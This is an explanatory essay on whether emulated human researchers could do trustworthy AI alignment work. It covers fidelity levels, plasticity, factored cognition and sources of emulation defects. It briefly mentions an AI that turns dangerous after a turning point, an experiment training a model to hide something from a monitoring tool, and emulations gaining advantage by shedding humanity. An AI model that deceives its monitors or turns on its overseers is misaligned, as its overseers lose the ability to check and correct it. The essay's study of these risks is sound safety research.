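# Emulated human researchers for AI alignment: how faithful a copy must be before its judgement can be trusted

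## What an emulated researcher is and why one might help with AI alignment

Whole brain emulation means building a computer model that produces the behaviour of one particular brain by reproducing its internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail. An emulated researcher would be an emulation of a working scientist (the original) that does research. A small circle of neuroscientists and AI safety researchers has discussed using emulated researchers to make progress on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so the arguments for and against the proposal rest on neuroscience, analogy and reasoning.

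Suppose the proposal works, and a team has a running copy of a respected alignment researcher that talks like her and remembers her old papers. The team gives it a method for keeping a powerful AI system under control, and after the equivalent of several years' study, the copy reports that the method is safe. Nobody else can check its argument in the time available. If the researcher herself had said the method was safe, the team might reasonably have gone ahead. They now have to decide how much of that confidence to place in the copy.

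### The shortage of researcher time

Trial and error is a poor guide in alignment, because a system's good behaviour today may be weak evidence of how it will behave once it is more capable. In an interview reported in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described the worst scenario as an AI that works reasonably well up to some turning point and then becomes dangerous in a way that people can no longer avoid. In that scenario, someone has to find the flaw before the turning point, largely by thinking.

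In 2025 perhaps only 1,100 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical research. Experienced people who could supervise newcomers were even scarcer. A senior researcher takes many years to train, but a copy of one would already have that training, and the team could make as many copies as its computers could run.

The copies could also run fast. At 100 times human speed, a century of one person's thought would fit into a calendar year, and a hundred copies at that speed would put in 10,000 researcher-years over the same twelve months. The economist Robin Hanson, in a talk that the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises, expects an economy of emulations to run much faster than people and to consist mostly of copies of the most productive humans. Alignment research would borrow the same logic: choose the best person once,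 then have her many times over. The organiser of an online dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), saw in this a third option beside slowing AI down and making alignment researchers more productive, which was to "simply" run the researchers faster. ("Uploading" is the common informal word for emulating a person.)

This multiplication somewhat overstates the gain. Faster thinking doesn't make experiments on AI systems run faster, and one mind working for 10,000 years would not produce what a field of different minds would in the same time. The emulation would also need a lot of hardware. The website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a survey of the field by the biologist Niccolò Zanichelli and his co-authors, puts the requirements for a human-scale model at about 10 exaFLOP/s (10 billion billion arithmetic operations a second) and one to three petabytes of memory. Running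 it a hundred times faster would require roughly a hundred times as many operations a second. Still, even a tenth of the calculated gain would be 1,000 researcher-years a year, more than the whole technical field supplied in 2025.

### Scan, translate, run

Making an emulation would take three steps, which Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe at length.

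The first step is to scan the person's brain, both before and after death. While she is alive, instruments record how often and when her neurons fire, though in a human brain these recordings would cover only a small sample of cells. After she dies, technicians capture the brain's structure by fixing it chemically, cutting it into sections some tens of nanometres thick and imaging every section. Software then traces each neuron through the stack of images to produce a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) between them. A team that made its emulated researcher this way could not ask the original what she thinks, because she would be dead.

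The second step is to translate the map into equations. A wiring diagram shows which neurons touch but not how strongly a signal passes at each contact or how readily each cell fires, so modellers have to put numbers on both. They also have to choose how much biology to include. They can treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, or model the ion channels in its membrane. They can hold the strength of a synapse fixed or let it change with use, as real synapses do. Most neuroscientists think this lasting change, called synaptic plasticity, underlies long-term learning. Where recordings are missing, modellers must infer the numbers from structure alone, and Zanichelli and colleagues concede that this leaves many of those numbers unconstrained. In a talk that Rao (2024) summarises in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, Randal Koene,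 founder of the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, calls this step the "translation challenge" and regards it as an important missing link.

A computer then runs the model by stepping its equations forward in time, feeding them input from a real or simulated body and surroundings, and turning the activity of the model's motor neurons into speech or typing. Modellers compare the result with recordings and behaviour from the living brain. If they find a mismatch, they recheck the scan or the equations.

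### Why a convincing conversation is weak evidence

A program can sound like a person without reproducing how a person's brain works. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore distinguish emulation from simulation, following Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing those causes at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

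Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and repeat her opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to specify her brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none.

The difference matters for the team's decision. A simulation does best on material like its training data, which includes most of what friends and colleagues would bring up in conversation. A new alignment method is unlike anything in the researcher's past, so a simulation can misjudge it while still sounding entirely like her.

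Knowing that the copy is an emulation also leaves open how faithful it is. Zanichelli and colleagues measure faithfulness separately, by how well a model's predictions match the biological reference, and set only minimum requirements for the word "emulation". In the short version on the survey's website, the model must cover approximately all neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, distinguish cell types, use at least point neurons and run at the timescale of neuronal spikes. The list omits plasticity, so a model could qualify without being able to learn. A "whole brain" emulation can also lack some neurons. The full text requires 90% of neurons, while the website requires 95% of neurons across 95% of brain volume. Under the 90% rule, a human emulation could lack 8.6 billion of about 86 billion neurons.

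Fidelity means how closely an emulation's workings and behaviour match those of the original on stated measures, so a claim of high fidelity is meaningless until someone names the measures. A defect is a difference from the original, caused by copying or running the emulation, that changes how it thinks. Many differences will not be defects, but it is hard to tell which are because, as Zanichelli and colleagues admit, nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

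### What passes from the person to the copy

Advocates have sometimes written as if the method itself made an emulation trustworthy. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports early-stage technology, described emulation as a way to make software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". A working group at its next workshop spoke of entities "aligned by default", according to Rao.

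The basic reasoning is sensible. Lisa Thiergart, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended it in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* while comparing emulations with a neural network that merely learns to predict brain activity. An emulation shares the deep structure of a human brain, and we know from many living humans how minds with that structure turn out. We have no such precedent for the network. But she added that the argument holds in proportion to how faithful the emulation is. The whole proposal depends on this condition, because trust in the researcher carries over to her copy only as far as the copy is faithful in the respects that matter for the question at hand.

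Suppose, for illustration, that the original would be right about nine in ten such safety questions, each with a yes-or-no answer. Suppose also that the copy reaches her verdict nine times in ten, and that its departures from her verdict are unrelated to whether she would have been right. The copy is then right 82% of the time, so the error rate has nearly doubled, from 10% to 18%. The assumed rate of agreement is the weak point, because nobody can look up the verdict the original would have given on a question she never considered.

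In the same dialogue Sandberg asked whether emulation would yield human-like systems or "humanish" ones, which look and behave similarly but work differently inside. He was fairly hopeful, because human minds mostly fail in ways that people recognise and the structure copied from the brain makes the human-like outcome more likely. A project that advanced could also run experiments to see whether the causes of the copy's responses look like normal biological causes. His hope seems fair, but it assumes that researchers know what normal causes look like for something as diffuse as being persuaded by an argument. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has also founded AI safety organisations, was warier in the interview that Wiley reports. He imagined an "uncanny valley" of highly capable emulations that are not quite human, and wondered whether an emulation might even gain some advantage by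 giving up part of its humanity.

"Trust" also covers several things that a defect could damage separately. Competence is the ability to do the work, such as proving a lemma or finding a bug, and others can often check it by looking at the result. Values are what the emulation cares about. According to Rao's summary of the 2024 workshop, Maria Avramidou of Oxford argued that a successful emulation should start with the values of a biological human, so developers would not have to specify them. She also asked how those values might shift as emulations copy themselves and adapt to new surroundings. Such a shift is an example of drift, a gradual change in beliefs, values or reasoning while an emulation runs. An accurate scan does not prevent drift.

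Judgement is the hardest of the three to check. It means deciding what to work on, which arguments to believe and whether one's own work is wrong, in cases where no outside check gives the answer. Deciding whether a method is safe depends mostly on judgement. An emulation with excellent competence and decent values could still be too easily satisfied with its own proofs.

Even an exact copy would have only the original's judgement. In the comments on the 2023 dialogue, one person thought that a community of ordinary alignment researchers with a hundred years to work could probably solve alignment, if a solution exists. Another guessed that the same community would settle on a plausible-sounding non-solution and that everyone would die at the end of the hundred years. Neither was talking about copying errors. If the second commenter is right, running emulated researchers faster would mostly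 get them to a wrong answer sooner, even if the copies were perfect.

### From the 2008 roadmap to the present

The proposal grew out of work with other aims. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, which followed a workshop in Oxford, set out what emulating a human brain would require. Carboncopies lists Hanson and Koene among the workshop participants who contributed to the roadmap.

On 16 March 2019, Carboncopies held a workshop on emulation and AI safety. Wiley writes that the main question was whether emulation would reduce the danger by letting people keep pace with AI or increase it, for instance by giving enormous power to one malicious upload. Tallinn doubted the first idea and compared it to helping horses compete with cars. Koene also worried that emulation research might reveal how to build dangerous AI, but he and Sandberg concluded that it need not, because researchers can copy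 neurons without understanding the algorithms they carry out.

By 2023 many people in the field expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what human minds can) much sooner than before, and emulation began to look worth speeding up. About thirty researchers met in Oxfordshire on 22 and 23 May to discuss this strategy. The Foresight Institute's account of the meeting lists three conditions for it, none of which concerns the accuracy of the copies: general AI must not arrive extremely soon, a concerted effort must be able to speed emulation up considerably, and the hurry must not create other risks or ethical problems.

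At that meeting David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, presented the most specific plan so far. His team would swell brain tissue with a polymer so that light microscopes could resolve its synapses, and tag the proteins that govern signalling with fluorescent markers. They would use slices of human brain and small lab-grown clumps of human neurons to learn how structure produces activity. Machine learning would supply parameters that the scan could not. He called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. The microscopes alone would cost on the order of $100 billion. But he wrote in the comments on the dialogue about his plan that uploads from any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He added that he did not think the plan would save the world even if that problem were solved, which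 was part of why he was no longer pursuing it.

More than sixty people attended the follow-up in Berkeley in May 2024. The discussion was split between high-fidelity copies and cheaper low-fidelity models built from partial data. Rao still called whole brain emulation "a theoretical construct" there.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Working models exist only for small animals such as worms and flies, and even those are incomplete. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and people have fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. In a recent review, Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues argue that measurement limits the fidelity of a copy of a particular person more than computing power does, according to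 *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* in The Brighter Side of News. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay based on a year of research, finds it plausible that a human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades, though not within the next few years. Its author took up brain emulation mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI but, given how fast AI is moving, is now less certain that it would.

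## What an emulation must reproduce to do research

How faithful a copy must be depends on its use. A neurologist studying how seizures spread could learn a lot from an emulation that had lost all the patient's memories. A family that wants to hear a dead relative's stories again needs those memories, but not the relative's ability to do algebra. For alignment research, the copy must be able to study something new for years and then give a sound opinion, which is among the most demanding uses anyone has proposed.

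### The levels in the 2008 roadmap

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom set out several levels of success, each more demanding than the last, so that researchers could state which level a project had reached.

| Level | Name | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at a chosen size scale, with their properties and interactions |
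| 1b | Complete scan | A full three-dimensional scan of a brain at high resolution |
| 2 | Brain database | A database that joins the scan to the parts list and so maps the low-level components of that brain |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with a good range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour typical of the species, including its capacity to learn |
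| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, more like that brain's than any other's, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a human role, such as a job, and win acceptance in it |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A true continuation of the original person |

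Level 3 is the lowest level at which an emulation runs, but a level 3 emulation could pass convincingly from sleep to waking and still be unable to follow a sentence. A level 4 emulation would behave like a human being, but not like any particular person. It could learn, so the team could in principle educate it, but it would lack the original researcher's training and track record, which were the reasons for copying her. Research therefore needs both the ability to learn, which appears at level 4, and the original's memories and skills, which appear at level 5.

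The early copies that davidad expects might remember most of what the original knew, yet fail level 4 because they could form no new memories. This would reverse the order that the numbering suggests, in which the ability to learn comes first.

The test at level 5 is also looser than it sounds, because it only requires the copy to resemble the original more than it resembles anyone else. A copy that thought as the original does after two nights without sleep would pass. That standard is sensible for recognising an individual, and the roadmap says that someone who knew an animal should be able to recognise its emulation. A team relying on a safety verdict needs a narrower and stricter standard, under which the copy weighs arguments very nearly as the original would.

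Level 6a is closer to an employer's idea of success, because the test is whether the emulation can do a particular job. In the limiting case, people who knew the original researcher could not tell the copy's answers from hers. But whether colleagues accept someone in a role depends on what they can see, and a researcher with poor judgement can keep her job for a long time if her mistakes are slow to come out.

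### Why consciousness and identity are not requirements

The last two levels, 6b and 6c, concern questions that philosophers have not settled, and the roadmap leaves them aside to concentrate on levels 1 to 5. The team can mostly do the same, because the validity of a proof does not depend on whether its author was conscious, and a bug is real whether or not the copy that found it counts as the original researcher.

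Both questions can still matter in practice. Consciousness may contribute to reasoning, for instance by making one piece of information available to many brain processes at once. A copy that lacked it would then reason worse, and the team could measure that loss without a theory of consciousness. The copy's beliefs about its identity could also affect its conduct. If it decided that the original's promises were another woman's, it might feel free to break them. The team would have to investigate that as a question about the copy's values.

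The soundness of an emulation's proofs does not depend on whether it is right to run a possibly conscious being a thousand times, though that is a serious ethical question.

### Thinking that takes seconds

The fastest parts of research, such as recalling a lemma, seeing that an inequality points the wrong way and drawing the next inference, depend on spikes passing through synapses whose strengths the brain set long before. Many of the receptors at those synapses are ionotropic, meaning they respond to a signal by immediately changing the flow of ions (charged atoms) into the receiving cell. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Steven Byrnes (2023), an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, considers this signalling easy to model.

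In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, davidad set out the standard argument for leaving most of the brain's chemistry out of an emulation. People react quickly, so their individual neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse, so the rest of the signal must be electrical. In brain tissue, voltages exist only across membranes. It follows that thinking happens at membranes and synapses, and that a modeller can ignore slower machinery such as gene regulation.

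This seems right for thoughts that take only a few seconds, and such thoughts can still be new. In the comments on the dialogue, Byrnes gave the example of an upside-down purple tree. Someone who has never thought about one can immediately answer questions about it by combining things already stored in the brain. A copy that was faithful only over seconds could do this too. It would even be somewhat useful in research, because much of what people want from a senior colleague is her first reaction to a proposal.

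A commenter called Tsvi objected that most of what people care about takes more than five minutes and requires thinking, and that thinking may depend on slower changes, including changes to synapses. An emulation that reproduced only the electrical circuitry might manage tasks that the brain has already "compiled into low-level code" but fail at the rest. If so, davidad's argument from reaction times shows only what a brain needs to react.

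### Thinking that takes minutes or hours

To follow a long argument, a researcher has to keep in mind the claim, the current assumptions and the point she is trying to reach. Neuroscientists attribute this working memory partly to neurons that keep firing after a stimulus ends, especially in the prefrontal cortex, and partly to changes in synaptic strength that fade within seconds or minutes.

Those brief changes are also a kind of plasticity, so a copy "without plasticity" could lack only the lasting changes, or it could have every synapse completely fixed. A copy that lacks only the lasting changes can still follow an argument but won't remember it next week, while one with fixed synapses may lose track of the argument halfway down the page. The first case seems more likely in practice, because modellers have had workable equations for the brief changes since the 1990s.

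Over these minutes and hours, a researcher also becomes more alert or more tired, and more or less willing to stay with a problem. Chemicals such as dopamine and noradrenaline cause much of this, largely through a slower class of receptors called metabotropic receptors. Byrnes explains that these receptors start a chain of signals inside the cell, which can have almost any effect over almost any length of time. For example, the chain might alter how the cell's synapses change, or switch genes on and off. An error here could plausibly leave a copy with all the researcher's knowledge but a different sense of when it has thought about something long enough.

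Another possible requirement is priming, the way a recent thought makes related thoughts come more easily. Byrnes thinks a concept is easier to recall and use if one thought about it three hours ago than if one last thought about it yesterday, and he suspects that emulations may need this effect to do good science. He remembered reading about a possible molecular mechanism but could not find the paper, so this remains a conjecture.

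His evidence that neurons can work on such a schedule is the way animals learn to avoid new tastes. By his account, an animal learns to avoid a new taste if it feels sick a few hours later, but not if it feels sick within minutes or only after days. Adaikkan and Rosenblum, in a 2015 paper that Byrnes cites, found a likely explanation in the insular cortex, a region that handles taste. A new taste sets off two molecular processes in the neurons there. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste, and one subsides after about three hours, the other after about eight. Presumably, nausea signals that arrive while these processes are active interact with them.

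The shellfish example shows that a neuron's response can depend on what happened five hours earlier. Someone who recorded the neuron for only a few seconds at a time would find the data baffling. If scientific thinking relies on anything similar, a copy that lacked it would still understand a definition it read in the morning, but would be less likely to think of it in the afternoon, when it needed the definition for a new problem. Its colleagues would probably think the researcher was having a slow day.

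### Thinking that takes days or months

Learning a new field takes weeks at least, and so does changing one's mind about something important. On the usual account, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, takes in new facts and events quickly, and the cortex absorbs them over weeks or longer, partly during sleep. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear in the process. Byrnes accepts that lasting learning happens mainly in and around synapses, but he thinks neurons also store some information in the nucleus, by changing which genes are active, and that this effect is too large to ignore.

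The organiser of the dialogue recalled davidad comparing a copy without this machinery to the patient H.M. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of H.M.'s hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could converse normally and remember his childhood, and he scored 112 on a standard intelligence test, slightly higher than before the operation. But he could form almost no new memories of facts or events. He once kept the number 584 in mind for a quarter of an hour by rehearsing it, but about a minute after he stopped he had no memory of it.

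H.M.'s test score suggests that much reasoning survives without new long-term memories. But a copy with no lasting plasticity anywhere would be worse off than he was, because it could not improve with practice. The rest of H.M.'s brain could still change, and over several days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, while insisting each time that he had never tried it before.

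The copy also could not be persuaded of anything for long. Suppose that on Monday a colleague shows it a serious flaw in its favourite approach to alignment, and it agrees. By Tuesday it has forgotten the objection and returned to its old opinion. One advantage is that bad arguments would have no lasting effect. But everything the copy knew about alignment without looking it up would date from the day of the scan, and in a young field that knowledge would soon be outdated.

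### Would a copy that cannot learn be any use?

Commenters on davidad's plan argued at some length about whether an emulation without synaptic plasticity could do research. One proposed a test case based on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students whose problems GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, could not solve. The commenter asked whether an emulation of a gold medallist, copied just before she walked into the exam but without synaptic plasticity, would do about as well as she would.

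The commenter thought it would, but wasn't very sure. The hunch came partly from a conversation with Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had won a gold medal himself. The commenter remembered Nanda saying that he solved problems by introspecting very hard until the answer suddenly appeared, but acknowledged that this might be a "butchered impression" of what he had said.

Byrnes had no strong opinion about the exam, but thought the medallist does most of her figuring out during the weeks and months of practice beforehand. She probably does some more in the exam room, but perhaps so little that she could score decently without forming new long-term memories and building on them. If so, a good result would mainly show that the copy had kept what she had already learned.

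Byrnes described research as largely what the medallist did before the exam. People meet something they don't know how to do, work out how to do it, and then use what they learned to work out something further. He did not think emulations would be much use if they could not master fields that were new to them. His example was Edward Witten, a leading string theorist. A copy of Witten that could not grow intellectually would still know far more string theory than GPT-4, but it could not write the groundbreaking papers that the real Witten can. Byrnes pointed out that GPT-4 could already do the simpler jobs an army of copies might be given, such as monitoring the internet.

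Software has become much better at olympiad problems since 2023. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on that year's problems. The team could now get most of what the frozen medallist would offer without scanning anyone's brain, which supports Byrnes's case.

The same progress also counts somewhat against him. A language model's weights, the numbers that play roughly the part of synaptic strengths, normally stay fixed while it works, yet it gets through long problems by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back. An emulation with fixed synapses could perhaps do the same with a notebook. But a language model can take in hundreds of pages at once and refer back to any line, whereas a person can actively hold only a handful of items in mind. The emulation would therefore have to rely on its notes far more than the model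 does, while taking in much less of them at a time.

Suppose, generously, that a copy can work for an hour before it loses track of the problem, and that it begins each hour by reading its notes from earlier ones. At 250 words a minute, which is quick for technical prose, 7,500 words of notes take half the hour. Once the notes reach 15,000 words, the copy spends the whole hour reading and adds nothing. Summaries would help, but somebody has to decide what to leave out, and the copy cannot know which detail will matter in a month. Running the copy faster would not change this, because reading and thinking speed up together.

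Another commenter doubted that the copy would get even that far. Brains learn continuously while they process information, and the commenter found it implausible that many fairly short tasks could be done without that learning. H.M. is only weak evidence against this, because much of his brain could still change. Nobody's brain has lost all its lasting plasticity, so the exam-room case remains a thought experiment.

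### Splitting hard problems into short pieces

According to davidad, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had said that emulations that could not learn would be useless for reducing existential risk. davidad himself thought that the kind of thinking they could still do would be enough if "factored cognition" is true, but he had "a lot of uncertainty" about whether it is.

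Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can break a hard intellectual task into many small pieces, give each piece to someone who knows almost nothing about the rest, and combine the answers into a solution as good as one person could reach by thinking about the whole task. If this works for research, the team doesn't need a copy that remembers last week. It can run thousands of copies for a short time each, all starting from the same fresh state, and keep what they learn in the written questions and answers.

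The experiments on this have been small and not very encouraging. Ought, a non-profit research lab, reported one in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). The experimenters wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was valid. The method caught some bad arguments, because arguments for false claims tended to contain an implausible step. But the participants disagreed a great deal about individual steps, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments a few steps long.

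Safety arguments would be much longer, and small error rates compound. If judges are right about each step 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will get all twenty steps of an argument right only 36% of the time. The team could ask several judges about each step, but copies of the same researcher would tend to make the same mistake.

Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried something similar with a language model in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short passages of a book, then to summarise the summaries, until one remained for the whole book. People who had read the books rated about 5% of the best model's summaries as highly as the average human-written one. Many of the others read more like lists of events than coherent accounts. Some of the fault lay with GPT-3, which is weak by present standards.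 But the summaries lacked a sense of how the parts fit together, which is a likely result of splitting the work so that no one reads the whole book.

Some research can be split into small, separate tasks. To check a proof whose steps are all written out, a copy needs to see only one step at a time, plus the earlier results that step uses. But some flaws show up only when someone compares distant parts of an argument. An argument might use "honest" on page 3 to mean that an AI system never states a falsehood, and on page 40 to mean that it never misleads anyone. Each page can be sound on its own, so to catch the error, someone has to remember page 3 while reading page 40, or already suspect the problem and write a question about it.

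Somebody also has to divide up the task, notice when the division is poor and try another, which requires learning as the work goes on. If living researchers take this role, the project regains its long-term memory, but the main line of research moves at their pace. The team would then have a large supply of expert assistants without most of the speed that made emulation attractive.

### What five research tasks require

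Alignment researchers do several kinds of work, and a copy could be fit for one and useless for another. The table below shows which abilities five tasks draw on. The ratings are rough and assume a human researcher working in the ordinary way, with notes and a computer.

An emulation could run experiments even if its memory for recent work were poor. An alignment experiment might consist of training a small model to hide something and then testing whether a monitoring tool finds it. The code, logs and results are all on disk, so a copy that had forgotten yesterday's run could look it up. A copy could also criticise a paper largely from the original researcher's expertise, as long as the paper's main ideas existed when that researcher was scanned.

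Researchers choose an agenda partly by judging which ideas are promising, a skill they learn largely by watching their own projects fail over months or years. A copy without lasting plasticity would have the skill the original had when scanned, but could never improve it.

A researcher needs everything in the table to declare a method safe. She has to understand an unfamiliar method well enough to think of ways it could fail that its designers missed, keep the whole argument in mind, and decide that she has looked hard enough. This task also gives her colleagues less to check afterwards than any of the other four.

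| Task | Recall and inference (seconds) | Holding a train of thought (minutes to hours) | Lasting learning (days to months) | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking a proof | Essential | Needed for long steps; short ones split well | Little, if the mathematics is familiar | Little, once people agree on what the proof should show |
| Running an experiment | Essential | Essential when debugging | Some; logs and notes can replace much of it | Some, as in telling a discovery from a bug |
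| Criticising a paper | Essential | Essential | Some; more if the ideas are newer than the scan | Considerable, in deciding which flaws matter |
| Choosing an agenda | Essential | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Declaring a method safe | Essential | Essential | Essential for any new method | Essential, with little outside check |

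## Where defects come from

Each step in making an emulation can introduce defects, and the kind of defect depends partly on the step. A scan that misses synapses would probably leave the copy without some memories, whereas a bad setting in the simulation software would affect every neuron at once.

### Lost tissue and missed synapses

Some brain tissue will tear, fold or be lost while technicians prepare it. When a commenter on *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* asked what would happen if this destroyed 1% of the samples, another replied that it depends on where the losses fall. Losing 1% of the brain's neurons could mean losing the thalamus, a hub through which most sensory signals reach the cortex, and the copy would then seem brain-dead. A larger loss might go unnoticed if it were scattered thinly enough.

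If a copy lacked a thalamus, the defect would be obvious. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex would be harder to spot, because some patients with injuries there score well on intelligence tests but make disastrous decisions in their own lives.

The software that traces neurons through the images can also split one neuron in two, merge two into one, or miss synapses. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) gives the example of a fruit fly larva, where checks by hand suggested that the wiring diagram lacked some real synapses. Omissions like these could erase or distort what the original person knew, much as retrograde amnesia removes memories from before an injury.

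A human brain probably has at least 100 trillion synapses, so a scan that missed one in a thousand would miss 100 billion. If the missed synapses were random, most memories might survive, because the brain seems to spread each memory over many synapses. But software is more likely to miss small synapses than large ones, and new synapses tend to be small, so the errors could do the most damage to what the researcher had learned recently. Suppose that a month before the scan she found a counterexample to an argument she had long believed. A copy without that memory would believe the argument again and would not notice that it had forgotten anything.

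### Quantities the scan does not measure

davidad concluded from the speed of human reactions that fast thinking depends on membranes and synapses, but he called it a "highly unwarranted leap" to assume, as people often do, that a map of their shapes and connections is enough. A membrane is mostly a double layer of fatty molecules, but the proteins embedded in it turn chemical signals into electrical ones, start and end each spike, and release the chemicals that carry the signal onward. davidad guessed that at least dozens of these proteins differ enough to matter, for instance in how fast they act or which ions they respond to. The scan would have to show how densely each kind covers each part of each neuron.

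The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested an easier way. If the brain has only a few hundred types of neuron, and all cells of one type behave alike, modellers could identify each cell's type from its shape and look up its properties. davidad doubted this because learning changes the density of receptors at individual synapses, so two cells of the same type can differ depending on what the person has learned. A synapse's size might indicate its receptor density, which would make scanning much faster, but researchers would first have to check this by measuring densities in samples from every brain area.

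Those measurements are difficult because microscopes can distinguish only a limited number of coloured tags. Researchers could join several dyes into one multicoloured tag, or wash out one set of tags and add another if the tissue survives repeated washing. davidad put the chance that membrane proteins would block his plan at about 70%, and the chance that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would block it at about 30%. Lisa Thiergart had pointed out that glia affect how signals cross synapses and how fast those signals travel along neurons, so the argument from reaction times doesn't rule glia out. davidad agreed that they might matter, but expected that whatever they compute also depends on their membrane proteins.

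If modellers gave every synapse of one type the same average strength, the copy would keep the original researcher's wiring but lose much of what made her an expert. The copy might find two arguments equally familiar and not know which one she had rejected.

The reaction-time argument also leaves out slow learning. One commenter gave the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which remembers a temperature by adjusting the signalling inside a neuron. This takes several hours and requires the cell to make new proteins. A scan of the worm's synapses and membranes could miss that memory. The commenter did not know which other details of a brain, such as the exact position of a synapse or the subtype of a receptor, were safe to ignore, and doubted that anybody could know without a theory of what those details do.

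Slow chemistry may also affect how well a brain works from moment to moment. Linssen and Koene mention the COMT gene, whose protein breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. Some studies have linked a common variant of the gene to better working memory, apparently because it leaves more dopamine available. Other teams have often failed to repeat single-gene findings like this, so the example is shaky. Larger, more reliable genetic studies of intelligence, with over 200,000 participants, found hundreds of relevant places in the genome, each with a tiny effect. If brain chemistry works the same way, leaving out one mechanism might barely matter, but leaving out several hundred could noticeably change how well the copy thinks.

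### Wrong or missing rules

Modellers also have to choose equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs. A detailed model divides the cell into thousands of small compartments and calculates the voltage in each. Using fewer compartments takes less computation but gradually increases the error. According to Linssen and Koene, there is no established rule for how many are enough, and the answer depends partly on which inputs the modellers test. A simplified neuron could pass every test with ordinary inputs and still respond wrongly to an unusual one.

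A more serious problem is a rule that nobody knew to include. Steven Byrnes describes a case in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. When a baby suckles, a group of neurons in its mother's hypothalamus fires a burst together every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into her blood, which makes her breasts release milk. Gareth Leng and other physiologists wanted to know how the neurons synchronized their bursts, because neither synapses nor electrical junctions linked them.

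It took about twenty years to explain how oxytocin neurons burst together. In a computer model from 2008, the cells release oxytocin and endocannabinoids from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and these chemicals spread through the tissue to influence neighbouring cells. The cells were unusually easy to study, and everyone knew what the model was supposed to do. Somebody emulating a whole brain would have neither advantage for most of its circuits. With only the standard rules, the modelled neurons would fire but not burst together, and a modeller who had never heard of the pulses would see nothing wrong.

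The neurons behind delayed taste aversion would lead to a different kind of mistake. A laboratory that recorded them for only a few seconds at a time would probably treat the effect of an earlier meal as noise and fit a rule to the neurons' average behaviour. That rule might never describe them correctly.

Byrnes also doubts that the number of rules is small. In the thalamus, for example, some connections join three neurons instead of the usual two, and one of the three sends signals through a dendrite. In the brain's daily clock, star-shaped glia called astrocytes switch genes on and off over the course of the day and influence when an animal is active. Byrnes suspects there are many more such oddities, perhaps as many as there are circuits to understand. He thinks the circuits number at most in the low thousands, because people have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which also have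 to build the rest of the body. Emulating a brain without understanding it would be more attractive if a few types of neuron combined into thousands of different circuits, because a modeller could then study the types without having to understand each circuit.

### Numerical shortcuts

Even correct equations can give wrong results if the computer solves them too roughly. A simulator advances an emulation in time steps. Suppose each step lasts one millisecond, and two neurons should fire 0.1 and 0.9 milliseconds into one step. A simple simulator checks for spikes only at the end of the step, so it treats the two spikes as simultaneous. Any neuron that receives signals from both then gets them together, which makes it more likely to fire, and other neurons with similar inputs may fire in the same step. Linssen and Koene cite 2010 work by Hanuschkin and colleagues on this false synchrony, which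 gradually disappears as the time step gets shorter.

In an extreme case, false synchrony might resemble a seizure. A milder case could distort learning, because many synapses strengthen when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weaken when it fires just after. If the simulator puts both spikes at the same instant, it loses their order, and the copy may form associations that the original would not have. Modellers can prevent this with a shorter time step, but halving the step typically doubles the computation, so they will be tempted to stop shortening it as soon as the copy seems normal.

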